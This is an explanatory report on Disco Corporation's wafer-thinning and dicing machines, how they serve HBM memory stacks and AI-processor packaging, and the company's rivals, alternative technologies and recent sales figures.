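# Disco Corporation's wafer-cutting and grinding machines in the supply of AI chips

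## How Disco's machines thin and cut chips for AI processors

Disco Corporation is a Japanese company that makes machines for grinding silicon wafers thin and cutting them into chips, as well as the diamond wheels and blades that wear out in those machines. Mitsuo Sekiya founded it in 1937 as a grinding-wheel maker in Kure, a shipbuilding city in Hiroshima Prefecture. By 1968 it could make a cutting wheel 40 micrometres thick (a micrometre, or µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). No machine on the market could run such a wheel properly, and according to Disco's corporate history, the machine makers usually blamed the wheel when a job went wrong. So Disco built its own machines. It introduced its first semiconductor dicing saw in 1975 and its first wafer grinder in 1980. In 2004 Kenichi Sekiya, the founder's son, told Addison in *SEMI Oral History Interview* that success had also led the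 company into fields it knew too little about, even a fusion furnace, and that those projects failed. Disco's *History of Pursuit of Sustainability* dates the present strategy to 1992, when the company gave up a furnace business during a slump and decided to focus on cutting, grinding and polishing.

Thinning and cutting come late in chipmaking, after the circuits are complete, and for decades they attracted little attention. AI processors need these steps many times over, which could make Disco a chokepoint, meaning a supplier that buyers cannot replace quickly, so that its limits hold back everyone downstream. Whether it is one depends partly on what its machines do to the silicon.

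Chipmakers build circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across and about 775 µm thick. Each wafer carries many copies of the same chip, which are called dies once they are cut out. The circuits take up only a thin layer at the front. The rest of the silicon keeps the wafer stiff during manufacturing, and grinding later removes most of it.

An AI processor can work only as fast as data arrives from memory. An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines, while one stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has 2,048. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* puts the gain in data moved at 40-fold. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the memory is placed inside the processor's package. An HBM stack consists of thinned dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, on top of a base die that manages the data traffic. Vertical copper connections called through-silicon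 vias (TSVs) run through the dies. The stacks and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring in silicon or resin, and the interposer sits on a package substrate that connects it to the circuit board. Engineers call this arrangement a 2.5D package, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sells its version as CoWoS.

### Grinding and polishing

Before grinding, a machine covers the circuit side of the wafer with protective tape. The grinder holds the wafer face down and lowers a spinning wheel onto its back. The wheel's rim has abrasive grains, usually diamond, set in a porous bonding material, and the pores carry away the dust. As the outer grains wear out, the rim wears down and exposes fresh ones, which keeps the wheel sharp.

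Large grains cut faster and wear more slowly than small ones but damage the silicon more deeply, as Disco's *Tech Briefing 2025* (2025) explains. Grinders therefore start with a coarse wheel and finish with a fine one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Si Characterization on Thinning and Singulation Processes for 2.5/3D HBM Package Integration* that the coarse wheel removes up to 80% of the wafer.

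Silicon is brittle, and even the fine grinding wheel leaves a damaged layer of microcracks, displaced atoms and patches where the crystal has lost its order. Polishing removes this layer. Disco sells machines that polish with a dry wheel, a pad and a chemical liquid, or a plasma that etches the surface. The pad and liquid give the cleanest surface, and the plasma is for dies that must be especially strong. Some products need no polishing.

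Choi's group, at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, tested how much the surface finish affects thinned wafers. They ground blank 780 µm wafers down to 120, 90 and 60 µm, finished some with a fine wheel and some with a still finer one, and polished others with a chemical slurry. They then bent samples until they broke. The polished wafers were the smoothest, held the least leftover stress and were the hardest to break. The finer wheel left a rougher surface than the other wheel, which the researchers suspect was due to wheel marks it failed to remove, or to warping.

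Besides causing microcracks, thinning can ruin a wafer by damaging its edge. The rim is rounded, so grinding the wafer to a small fraction of its thickness leaves a sharp, overhanging edge, which chips and can send a crack across the wafer. To avoid this, manufacturers use edge trimming, in which a blade cuts a step around the rim before grinding, slightly deeper than the final thickness, so that the thinned wafer has a square edge. Very thin silicon also warps under stresses that thicker silicon resists, and a warped die does not meet its neighbour evenly when a machine tries to join them. Uneven thickness becomes apparent later still, when some of the copper vias stick out further than others.

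Disco's machines grind and dice wafers that are nearly finished and very expensive. Disco warns in its *Tech Briefing 2023* (2023) that a single failure in either step can degrade a whole wafer, and that the chip factory usually cannot replace it immediately.

### Cutting the wafer into dies

Every cutting method follows the streets, the blank strips between neighbouring dies. In blade dicing, the oldest method, a thin diamond disc saws through the wafer and a little way into the sticky tape that holds it on a frame. The blade removes a strip of silicon, chips the edges of the cut and throws off particles, including bits of the tape's glue. Chipping on the back tends to get worse as the wafer gets thinner, according to Disco's guidance on thin wafers. TweakTown's *SK hynix to change wafer cutting for HBM4 memory and 400-layer NAND* gives about 100 µm as the typical thickness for mechanical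 cutting.

The lost width matters more for small dies than for large ones. Streets 50 µm wide would take up about 9% of the silicon if the dies were 1 mm square, and 1% if they were 10 mm square. *DISCO Corporation, The World Leader In Semiconductor Capital Equipment For Cutting, Grinding* (Patel, 2022) makes the same point about very small chips. Processors and HBM dies are large, so newer cutting methods benefit AI hardware more by keeping dies strong and clean than by saving silicon.

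Advanced processors also have fragile insulation, called low-k, between their wiring layers, and it peels when a blade hits it. Manufacturers therefore usually coat the wafer with a protective film, burn a groove through the fragile layers with a laser, wash off the film and debris, and then saw through the silicon below.

Laser ablation cuts that groove. Each pulse melts and vaporises a spot on the surface, and the expanding plasma sends out a shock wave that scatters molten debris. Nanosecond pulses (billionths of a second) keep heating silicon that is already hot, so they cut deep but damage the material around the cut. Femtosecond pulses, a million times shorter, end before the heat can spread, so they leave little thermal damage. However, each one removes less material, and the laser heads cost more and wear out sooner. Disco began work on femtosecond lasers around 2009 and had shipped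 nearly 100 units by December 2025. TweakTown reports that SK hynix, the Korean memory maker, plans to use them for its HBM4 wafers, which it describes as too thin for the older methods.

In stealth dicing, the machine focuses a laser inside the wafer to form a weakened layer along each street without cutting the surface. An outside force then pulls the dies apart along that layer. Disco introduced its stealth dicing saws in 2007 in an alliance with the laser company Hamamatsu Photonics. The process needs no water, makes few particles and loses almost no wafer width to the cut. Patel noted in 2022 that it was used mostly for specialty devices and very small dies, and that metal in the streets and peeling layers hindered wider use.

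Dicing before grinding, or DBG, reverses the usual order. A saw cuts partway into the front of the full-thickness wafer, and a grinder then removes the back until it reaches the cuts and the dies separate. This avoids moving whole wafers after thinning, so fewer break, and Disco says it also keeps backside chipping to a minimum. Patel counted five Disco machines in one such line, plus blades, wheels and tape. Disco's *SDBG (Stealth Dicing Before Grinding) Process* describes a variant that replaces the partial saw cut with a stealth laser, which narrows the streets and strengthens thin dies.

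Choi and colleagues also compared cutting methods and found that dies from stealth dicing were stronger than those cut by blade or laser. The ranking is useful, but the printed numbers are not, probably because the unit is wrong. A breaking load of 153 kilograms-force on a 60 µm die of that size would mean a stress well over 100 gigapascals, far more than silicon can bear, while grams-force would give an ordinary value. The wafers were also blank, with none of the wiring layers that make real streets hard to cut.

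### From DRAM wafer to memory stack

When a DRAM wafer leaves the main factory, its copper vias reach only partway through the silicon. In the process described in Disco's 2023 briefing, a blade first trims the wafer's edge. The wafer then goes face down onto a temporary carrier, a stiff disc, because at its final thickness it would be too thin to handle without support. The grinder then thins the wafer from the back, stopping just short of the buried ends of the vias.

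A separate step, the TSV reveal, removes the last of the silicon over the copper tips so that they stick out. The grinding must be even because the tips may stay buried where the wafer is slightly too thick and stick out too far where it is too thin. The factory then forms bumps, tiny metal contacts that will join one die to the next. It transfers the wafer to a tape frame, takes off the carrier, and separates the dies with a blade or by stealth dicing.

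Plain DBG is poorly suited to this sequence because it would split the wafer into dies during grinding. The factory still needs the wafer whole to expose the vias and add bumps.

Machines then stack the dies. In one common method, they press the dies together with a film of insulating glue between them. SK hynix instead places all the dies, melts the solder in a single heating and fills the gaps with moulding compound. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper, would remove the need for solder bumps but require even cleaner cuts.

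One bad die that cannot be repaired ruins the whole stack, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. If 1 die in 100 had a hidden crack that no test caught, 12% of stacks with twelve DRAM dies and a base die would fail (1 − 0.99¹³), as would 16% of stacks with sixteen DRAM dies and a base die. A memory maker therefore has good reason to pay for slightly better grinding and to be slow to change a process that works.

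### The rest of the package

Besides memory, a 2.5D package contains a processor, which comes from a separate wafer that is also thinned and cut. The base dies of the HBM stacks start on a logic wafer with TSVs. In Disco's breakdown, the DRAM dies go onto this wafer before it is cut, and the finished stacks go through another grinding and cutting step.

Next, the packaging plant sets processors and memory stacks on an interposer wafer and covers them with resin. A grinder removes the excess resin. The plant then thins the interposer from the other side, exposes its vias and cuts the assembly into separate units, which go onto substrates.

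| Part | Grinding | Cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Back of the wafer | Laser groove, then blade |
| DRAM dies | Back of the wafer, on a carrier | Edge trim; then blade or stealth laser |
| Base die and HBM stack | Base wafer, then the assembled stacks | Stacks cut apart |
| Interposer and moulded assembly | Resin on top, silicon underneath | Assembly cut into units |
| Package substrate | None | Blade |

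Replacing a silicon interposer with a cheaper resin one can reduce the number of thinning, grinding and cutting steps, but several newer designs add steps. Disco counts three for a silicon interposer: thinning, resin grinding and the final cut. It counts two for a resin interposer, which has no silicon to thin. A resin interposer with small silicon bridges inside, used for the densest wiring, takes five because the bridges need thinning and cutting and the resin needs grinding twice. Newer processors with the power wiring on the back of the die need thinning twice instead of once.

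### How thin the dies have to be

JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, limited the height of an HBM stack to 720 µm through the HBM3E generation and raised the limit to 775 µm with HBM4. In an August 2026 conference talk covered by Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Jaesik Lee of SK hynix explained that a processor wafer is 775 µm thick and a cold plate has to lie flat across both processor and memory, so a taller stack would stick up above the processor.

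The height limit restricts how thick each die can be. A stack with N DRAM dies has N + 1 levels, counting the base die. If all levels are equally thick, each can be at most the height limit divided by N + 1, including the bumps and filler between dies.

| Stack | Height limit | Levels | Most per level | Share of a 775 µm wafer ground away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-high, HBM3E | 720 µm | 9 | 80 µm | at least 90% |
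| 12-high, HBM3E | 720 µm | 13 | 55 µm | at least 93% |
| 12-high, HBM4 | 775 µm | 13 | 60 µm | at least 92% |
| 16-high, HBM4 | 775 µm | 17 | 46 µm | at least 94% |

The dies must be thinner than this, but published figures differ on how thin. Analysts cited by the research firm TrendForce estimate about 50 µm for 12-high stacks and 30 µm for 16-high, which would mean grinding away 94% and 96% of the wafer's thickness. Tom's Hardware gives around 50 µm for SK hynix's 16-high dies. That cannot be right, since sixteen such dies would be 800 µm thick without any bumps or base die, and the same article later gives a thickness below 50 µm.

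By a rough estimate, each die in SK hynix's 16-high stack is about 41 µm thick. A 12-high HBM4 stack has thirteen dies of 50 µm, which leaves 125 µm for twelve gaps, or about 10 µm each. SK hynix says its 16-high stack halves the gap. At the same total height, sixteen gaps of 5 µm leave roughly 690 µm for seventeen dies.

Dies in real stacks vary in thickness, though. X-ray images in *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) show an older stack of four DRAM dies on a base die. The top die was about 120 µm thick, the other three were 75 to 80 µm and the base die was 150 µm, with 65 µm of bumps and polymer between levels. These figures are approximate and add up to more than the sample's measured height of 700 µm. If the top and base dies of a 16-high stack were each 100 µm thick, the fifteen dies between them would have to be 33 µm each, close to the analysts' figure.

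DRAM dies would still need to be thinned further if the height limit for HBM stacks were raised. TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) describes talks about a higher limit for the generation after HBM4, and DIGITIMES expects stacks of up to 20 DRAM dies in coming generations. With the base die, such a stack would have 21 levels. At a height of 900 µm, each level would get about 43 µm, less than in a 16-high stack today.

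Nvidia's B100 has two large processor dies surrounded by eight HBM stacks, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*. Newer products use taller stacks. In January 2026, SK hynix showed a module with 12-high memory for Nvidia's latest servers, according to AMCHAM Korea's *Members' News*. TechInsights' teardown *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Floorplan Analysis* (2025) found twelve DRAM dies on one base die. Eight stacks of thirteen dies contain 104 thinned dies, not counting the processors and the interposer. With 8-high stacks, the total would be 72.

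A grinder thins a whole wafer at once, and a DRAM wafer yields hundreds of dies, so the memory in one accelerator uses a fraction of a wafer. The machines' workload depends on the number of wafers and the time each one takes. Going from 8-high to 12-high stacks raises the number of DRAM dies per accelerator from 64 to 96, so the same number of accelerators needs 50% more DRAM wafers, even if no dies are lost.

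## Market share, rivals and other ways to do the work

Disco sells most of the world's wafer grinders and dicing saws, but estimates of its share run from about 70% to more than 90%. In July 2021 the Taipei Times reported figures from the brokerage Nomura that put Disco's share of the semiconductor market at 81% for grinders and 73% for dicers. DIGITIMES put its share of wafer cutting and grinding equipment at 70–80% in January 2024. TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025) cites the highest figure, from the news site ZDNet, of over 90% of the world market for grinding and dicing machines.

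If all of these are right, Disco's rivals lost more than half of their share in under two years. More likely, the estimates are based on different measures, such as revenue and number of machines. Disco's sales in FY2025 were ¥437 billion, including consumables and service, so if its share was 90%, its rivals together could have sold at most about ¥49 billion of comparable products. Tokyo Seimitsu's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the First Quarter* (2026) show that this rival sold ¥28.5 billion of chip equipment in April–June 2026 alone. Much of that was test equipment, but if even half was saws and grinders, 90% is probably too high.

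ZDNet's figure covers the whole market, although it appeared in an article about SK hynix's HBM supply chain. There seems to be no public estimate for HBM alone, so anyone who calls Disco a near-monopolist in HBM is inferring it from the general figures. The inference is reasonable because chipmakers working with thin, expensive dies have good reason to choose the most experienced supplier. But SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and if one of them qualified a second supplier, Disco's share could fall quickly.

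Disco's lead does not extend to chemical mechanical polishing (CMP), the wet process that flattens wafers with a pad and slurry. Patel noted in 2022 that Disco had a very low share of that market. Applied Materials had most of it and Ebara most of the rest.

### Why customers stay

Disco's *有価証券報告書* (2026), the annual securities report it filed that June, describes how the company wins orders. A prospective customer provides a sample, and Disco's engineers cut or grind it free of charge, trying different machines, blades or wheels, and settings such as spindle speed and how fast the work moves past the spindle. Small changes in these settings greatly alter the result, and Disco says customers cannot easily find the right ones themselves. The customer sees the result and the products and settings used before deciding whether to buy.

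By that point the customer has a recipe tuned to a Disco machine running a Disco blade. A rival's machine may be just as good, but someone would have to find new settings for it and repeat the tests.

The test cuts also give Disco an early look at what chipmakers are planning, and they train engineers whom it could not easily hire, since few people know this work. Disco has more than 60 years of results to draw on, which it considers a very high barrier to newcomers. A high market share brings in more test cuts, which add to the data. Disco also makes its main parts itself, to save money and to make its machines harder to copy.

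All of this is Disco's own account, and there is less evidence from outside the company. TrendForce's summary of the ZDNet article describes a similar pattern in South Korea, but for materials rather than machines: Japanese suppliers have 20 to 30 years of data and customer trust, and a substitute can take years to qualify for mass production.

Disco's operating profit was 42% of sales in FY2025, compared with 20% for Tokyo Seimitsu. This suggests that buyers pay a premium for Disco's products, although the comparison is loose because Tokyo Seimitsu also sells test machines and measuring instruments. No single buyer has obvious bargaining power over Disco. TSMC, the only customer above the 10% disclosure threshold, accounted for 11% of sales.

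The value of the wafers gives customers another reason to stay with Disco. Suppose a finished wafer is worth $10,000 and a machine handles 100,000 of them over its life. If a cheaper machine ruined one more wafer in every thousand, the factory would lose $1 million. The discount would have to cover that loss and the cost of qualifying the machine.

These advantages are greatest for machines that cut with diamond. In its securities report, Disco lists the risk that a new technique could replace diamond wheels, and says it is developing laser and plasma methods for materials that diamond cuts poorly.

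### Rivals in saws and grinders

Tokyo Seimitsu, which trades as Accretech, is Disco's closest rival. It sells dicing machines, dicing blades, combined grinder-polishers, a high-rigidity grinder and CMP machines, so it overlaps with much of Disco's range. Its current HBM business, though, is mostly in probers, which test the dies on a wafer. Its chip-equipment orders doubled to ¥53.2 billion in April–June 2026, which the company attributed to probers for AI processors and HBM and to demand for testing in China, without mentioning saws or grinders.

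In August 2025 Tokyo Seimitsu (2025) announced that it had completed a plant in Nagoya, mainly to make machines that grind wafers for hybrid bonding. The plant should roughly double the group's grinder capacity. According to Quartr's *Tokyo Seimitsu (7729) Q3 2026 earnings summary*, the company expected these grinders to contribute to results from the half-year starting in October 2026. There is no public confirmation that a memory maker has qualified the company's new grinders or its saws for HBM.

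South Korea has had more success replacing Japanese suppliers at other steps than in grinding and dicing, where TrendForce says the country still depends on Disco. TrendForce names Korean companies that supply SK hynix's HBM lines with machines for etching, cleaning, bonding and inspection.

Chinese companies have also entered the market, including Hwatsing, which makes grinders, and GL Tech, which makes dicing saws. Their best opportunity is with Chinese chipmakers, which have their own reasons to buy locally. There is no public evidence that SK hynix, Samsung or Micron use these companies' machines on their HBM production lines.

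### Lasers

Rivals have a better chance of competing with Disco in lasers than in blades, because decades of experience with blades matter less there, but Disco has experience with lasers too. It reports in *Laser Saw Shipments Exceed 4,000 Units* (2026) that it took 18 years to ship its first 2,000 laser saws and only about six to ship the next 2,000. Disco presents laser saws as a complement to blades, and a customer that switches from a blade to a laser may buy the new machine from Disco as well.

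Disco has an important, long-standing partner in stealth dicing, Hamamatsu Photonics, which makes the "engine", the unit that generates the laser beam, shapes it and focuses it inside the silicon. Hamamatsu sells the engine to companies that build complete machines, though its *Laser Segment Business Briefing* (2026) does not name them. If Disco still buys the engine, the part that does the cutting is an exception to its policy of making key parts itself.

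Hamamatsu describes stealth dicing as practically the standard in memory. Chipmakers use it to mass-produce HBM3E and are preparing to use it for HBM4. Hamamatsu has developed an engine for dies less than 20 µm thick and is introducing another that trims wafer edges, a job Disco's machines do with a blade. Hamamatsu sells to machine makers, so it does not compete with Disco directly, but it could equip a competitor.

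SK hynix is reportedly considering femtosecond lasers as a new way to cut wafers. TweakTown, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, describes joint tests with several laser companies. The laser would either burn a groove along each street before another tool finishes the cut, or cut all the way through. DIGITIMES's *Next-gen semiconductor push* also reported in July 2025 that SK hynix was preparing to overhaul its wafer cutting.

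This is weaker evidence of a threat to Disco than it appears. TweakTown does not name the laser companies, so Disco may be one of them, and SK hynix said it had not decided anything. It is also doubtful that HBM4 needs a new cutting method. TweakTown gives the usual thickness for stealth dicing as about 50 µm and the thickness of HBM4 wafers as 20–30 µm, but the height of a 16-high HBM4 stack allows dies of roughly 33 to 41 µm, and Hamamatsu's newer engine can handle thinner silicon than that. SK hynix might still prefer femtosecond lasers for cleaner or stronger edges.

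TweakTown also reports that TSMC, Micron and Samsung have already adopted femtosecond lasers for advanced wafers. Disco has shipped nearly 100 femtosecond laser saws, only about 2.5% of all its laser saws, so other suppliers may well have a substantial part of this small market, though their exact share is unknown.

Disco argues that a production machine needs more than a good laser. Such short pulses concentrate so much energy that they wear out the optics, so the supplier must also manage replacement parts and keep the beam stable for years. Disco adds that factories often combine laser cutting with a blade or stealth dicing. Disco sells all three, so this argument serves its interests, but it is sound for the grooving method, which still needs a second tool. A full laser cut would reduce the need for Disco's other machines.

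More suppliers are coming. Hamamatsu expects its own femtosecond lasers to bring in revenue from 2028 and does not intend to reserve them for particular customers. The German laser maker Trumpf and its partner Lidrotec claim in Trumpf's *Semicon Korea trade fair* (2026) that their new process cuts wafers more than three times faster than a saw, with edges similar to those from plasma dicing. These are the vendors' own figures, and the speed is of little use for HBM until a memory maker shows that the thinned dies survive the process.

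### Hybrid bonding

Hybrid bonding could change which machines chipmakers need. It joins two surfaces made of copper contacts set in an insulator such as silicon dioxide. A plasma first activates the surfaces, and a cleaning step removes particles. A machine then lines up the copper contacts and presses the surfaces together at room temperature, and heating strengthens the bond. Solder bumps leave a gap that can absorb a little dirt or unevenness, but hybrid bonding leaves no gap, so a single particle can hold the surfaces apart and spoil the connections around it.

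Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two whole wafers in one step. This is fast, but it joins bad dies to good ones. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are randomly distributed, 81% of two-layer stacks will work, but only 28% of twelve-layer stacks (0.9¹²). The method suits products with few layers and high yields, such as image sensors and flash memory.

In die-to-wafer bonding, the factory cuts up one wafer, tests the dies and bonds only the good ones to another wafer. This is slower because the machine must place each die separately, but it avoids most of the waste. Disco lists HBM as a possible use of this method.

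In Disco's simplified diagrams, trimming, grinding and dicing make up four of the eight steps in the wafer-to-wafer route and six of the ten in the die-to-wafer route. Disco's *Tech Briefing 2024* (2024) adds that every extra layer in a wafer-to-wafer stack requires another round of edge trimming and grinding.

Grinders for bonded wafers have to be better because a wafer may go back after grinding to equipment in the main chip factory, where the limits on dirt and uneven thickness are much stricter. Disco has developed a grinder that corrects the wafer's shape and cleans it with chemicals inside the machine. Its published thickness measurements come from bare silicon, which is easier to grind evenly than a stack of bonded wafers. Tokyo Seimitsu's Nagoya plant is aimed at the same market. Customers will have to qualify a new grinder whichever company they choose, so their existing recipes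 give them less reason than usual to stay with Disco. The work also requires wet polishing, in which Applied Materials and Ebara have long experience.

### Plasma or a clean blade

Dicing faces the most direct challenge in the die-to-wafer route, because dirt from the cut can end up on the surface to be bonded. Plasma dicing avoids this by etching the streets away with reactive gas in a vacuum chamber, so no tool touches the wafer and the process creates no silicon fragments or molten debris. The usual method, the Bosch process, etches the silicon with one gas (SF₆) and protects the trench walls with another (C₄F₈). Panasonic and the American company Plasma-Therm, among others, have sold plasma dicers. Patel found in 2022 that chipmakers used plasma dicing mostly for specialty chips and very small dies.

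Disco's alternative to plasma dicing is a clean version of dicing before grinding. The blade cuts only partway through the wafer, so it never touches the tape or throws up glue. Disco also points out that plasma dicing uses a lot of energy and potent greenhouse gases.

Disco says its clean blade process gives bonding results equal to or better than those with plasma. It cites a 2023 conference paper by Fumihiro Inoue of Yokohama National University and colleagues, and a later one by Akito Hiro of the Belgian research centre imec and colleagues. The involvement of outside laboratories gives the claim some weight, but Disco's summary includes no particle counts or bonding yields. Judging by its title, the Yokohama paper is mainly about a temporary bonding method, though the imec paper's title describes a blade technique for minimising particles. The two papers make clean blade dicing a credible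 competitor to plasma, but Disco's summary does not establish that it is better.

It is also unclear how well the blade process would suit HBM, because memory makers still need the wafer whole after thinning. A factory could instead expose the vias and form the contacts after bonding, as in Disco's die-to-wafer diagram, but it would have to repeat that work for each layer of the stack.

Memory makers have some time to decide whether to adopt hybrid bonding. Evertiq's *HANMI Semiconductor launches TC BONDER 4 for HBM4* (2025) reports that some experts expected HBM4 to need it until JEDEC raised the height limit. Hanmi, which makes conventional bonding machines, expected to benefit. Yu (2026), in *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race*, describes SK hynix as preparing early for hybrid bonding. Daniel (2026), in *South Korean suppliers ramp up hybrid bonding R&D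 beyond HBM5*, reports that Korean suppliers are working on products for even later generations of HBM. A further increase in the height limit would reduce the pressure to switch.

### Packaging on panels

The package around the memory is also changing. Interposers are growing along with AI processors, and large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer, so packaging companies are developing rectangular panels. The table shows how many 100 mm square packages would fit, ignoring margins and the width of the cuts.

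| Format | Area | Packages | Area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round wafer, 300 mm | 707 cm² | 4 | 57% |
| Panel, 300 × 300 mm | 900 cm² | 9 | 100% |
| Panel, 510 × 515 mm | 2,627 cm² | 25 | 95% |
| Panel, 600 × 600 mm | 3,600 cm² | 36 | 100% |

The largest panel has about five times the area of the wafer but holds nine times as many packages.

Companies tried panels in the 2010s to make small, cheap packages. Most customers stayed with round wafers, so few suppliers developed the machines and materials that panels needed. Disco says most of its customers began working on panels in the 2020s, once large AI packages reached the limits of round wafers. Matching the quality of wafer processing is still difficult because panels warp and their square shape makes them grind differently from round wafers.

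The move from wafers to panels reopens competition for part of the market. A machine built for 300 mm wafers cannot take a 600 mm panel, so customers need new equipment and new recipes, and Disco's share of wafer machines does little to predict who will supply that equipment. But Disco started early, introducing a manual grinder for 600 mm panels in 2016 and an automatic one for panels up to 700 mm in 2024. It has delivered both grinders and dicers for panel work. The change would not affect the thinning and cutting of HBM dies, which would still come from round wafers.

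It is less clear how manufacturers will cut the package substrate under the interposer. They now cut resin-based substrates with blades, but larger ones vary more in thickness and expand differently from silicon when heated. Glass cores could solve both problems, but glass is hard to cut well, and stress from the resin layers can crack it, sometimes well after the cut. Disco is one of the companies developing a process for cutting glass, but no method yet has as strong a lead as Disco's blades have in silicon.

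## AI demand, sales and factory capacity

Disco's sales rose by 72% in the four years to FY2025, which was its sixth record year in a row. Operating profit that year was 42.3% of sales. Disco's securities report gives these figures:

| Year | Sales | Growth | Employees at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2021 | ¥253.8 billion | – | 4,258 |
| FY2022 | ¥284.1 billion | 12% | 4,553 |
| FY2023 | ¥307.6 billion | 8% | 4,886 |
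| FY2024 | ¥393.3 billion | 28% | 5,256 |
| FY2025 | ¥436.9 billion | 11% | 5,547 |

The workforce grew by only 30%, so sales per employee rose by about a third. The number of machines built per worker may have risen by less, because Disco has been selling more high-priced machines for advanced chips and a weaker yen raises the yen value of sales made in dollars.

### From shipment to sale

Disco counts a machine as shipped when it leaves the factory but records the sale only after the customer has inspected and accepted it (FilingReader, 2025), so shipments rise before sales when demand picks up. The two figures can differ widely in a single quarter but are close over a full year. In FY2025, Disco shipped ¥442.8 billion of goods and recorded sales of ¥436.9 billion. Some of the figures below are differences between the running totals Disco publishes.

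| Period | Shipments | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | ¥111.1 billion | ¥89.9 billion |
| July–September 2025 | ¥96.4 billion | ¥104.6 billion |
| October 2025–March 2026 | ¥235.3 billion | ¥242.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | ¥135.9 billion | ¥114.3 billion |

In April–June 2025, Disco's shipments exceeded its sales by ¥21 billion. In the next quarter, shipments fell but sales rose because customers accepted machines that had arrived earlier. Anyone looking only at sales that quarter would have thought demand was growing and missed the fall in shipments.

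Shipments can also be a misleading measure of demand. According to *Disco Corporation (DSCSY) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, machine shipments in April–June 2025 were more than ¥5 billion above plan, partly because customers brought projects forward from the following quarter. Orders would show demand earlier than shipments do, but Disco leaves them out of its securities report, arguing that they vary too much with customers' investment plans to be a good guide to later results.

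Disco's most recent quarterly shipments, for April–June 2026, were a record ¥135.9 billion, up 22% from a year earlier and above the ¥132.0 billion forecast in its *Consolidated Financial Results of Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Sales rose 27%, according to Quartr's *Disco (6146) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Shipments again exceeded sales by more than ¥21 billion, so many of the machines shipped that quarter would count as sales only in later quarters.

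In July Disco forecast a net profit of ¥73.8 billion for April–September 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *Disco lifts first-half profit forecast on steady AI equipment demand*). It earned ¥80.4 billion (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Disco Corporation Bottom Line Climbs In H1*), 9% more than forecast and 44% more than in the same half of 2025.

### Why good results can lower the share price

On 29 October 2025 Disco reported that first-half sales had risen 8.7% and operating profit 3.8%. The shares then fell 8.2% (Investing.com, *Disco shares drop 8.2% after earnings call*, 2025). The most likely reason is the forecast released with the results, which put October–December shipments at ¥101.6 billion, 7.9% less than a year earlier.

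The profit forecast was worse, with Disco's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Second Quarter of Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) projecting operating profit for the nine months to December at 3% below the previous year. Because profit had risen in the first six months, this implied a fall of about 16% in the last three. Disco's cautious exchange-rate assumption explains little of this. If Disco had assumed that the yen would stay where it was, it would have forecast shipments of ¥103.2 billion, still a decline.

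Figures in japanir.jp's *Financial Summary for Q3 FY2026 (Japanese Standards) (Consolidated)* (2026) imply that Disco's October–December sales were ¥109.3 billion, well above the forecast of ¥92.6 billion. Operating profit was about ¥47 billion, against a forecast of ¥33 billion. japanir.jp's *Notice Regarding Preliminary Figures for Individual Sales and Shipment Amounts* (2026) attributes a 16% rise in the parent company's shipments from the previous quarter to machines for generative AI.

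Disco forecasts only one quarter ahead because, it says, customers' willingness to invest changes too fast for anything longer. Investors therefore give each forecast a lot of weight, even though Disco often beats it. At the end of March 2026 the shares cost 49 times the year's earnings, up from 26 times a year before, and during FY2025 they traded between ¥22,640 and ¥81,000. Investors at that price are paying for years of future growth, so disappointing results could easily push the shares down, and a good quarter alone gives investors no reason to pay more.

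The shares fell again, by 3.8%, after a briefing in the first half of 2026, although Disco said that AI demand was strengthening, according to Investing.com's *Disco stock falls despite upbeat AI demand outlook*. They may have reacted similarly to the October 2026 forecast. An analyst note from 23 October, listed in Morningstar's *6146*, calls the company's fundamentals "undeterred by near-term outlook", which suggests the outlook was weaker than the results. These reactions are weak evidence of whether chipmakers need Disco's machines.

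### How much of the growth comes from AI

Disco reports its business as a single segment and describes AI demand in words. It says that in FY2025 demand was strong for HBM and advanced processors and recovered slightly from makers of PC and smartphone chips. Demand for power chips, which control electric current in cars and other equipment, stayed weak because electric-car sales had slowed. Disco had been preparing for growth in power chips. It sells a laser process called KABRA for slicing silicon carbide, a material that handles high power better than silicon, and still expects the market to expand over the long term.

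So AI growth had to make up for weakness elsewhere, and total sales probably understate how fast AI demand rose, though the size of the gap can't be calculated from total sales alone.

TSMC accounted for 11% of Disco's sales in FY2025, or ¥48.2 billion. Disco did not list it as a major customer the year before, so TSMC bought less than 10% that year, or under ¥39.3 billion. Its spending therefore rose by at least ¥8.9 billion, about a fifth of the growth in Disco's total sales. Not all of that was for AI, since TSMC also makes phone and PC chips.

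Much of the AI demand must also come from other companies. Disco's sales company in Taiwan had sales of ¥103.7 billion, so even if TSMC made all its purchases through it, other customers there, probably including outside packaging companies, bought more than TSMC did. No memory maker appears on the list of major customers, so SK hynix, Samsung and Micron each bought less than ¥43.7 billion, though together they could have bought more than TSMC.

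### Blades and wheels

Disco's machine sales depend on how fast customers are expanding, while its sales of consumables, such as grinding wheels, depend on how much customers use the machines they already have. If a factory with 20 grinders runs them 80% of the time instead of 60%, it wears out a third more wheels without buying any new machines. If it then adds five grinders, Disco gets a one-time sale of five machines and continuing sales of wheels for all 25.

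This happened on a larger scale in July–September 2025. Machine shipments fell from the previous quarter because customers had taken so many early, but shipments of consumables reached a record, which FilingReader links to customers' heavy use of their factories. Sales of consumables set another record in April–June 2026. Part of that rise came from the exchange rate, according to Quartr, so the number of blades and wheels sold grew by less than sales in yen.

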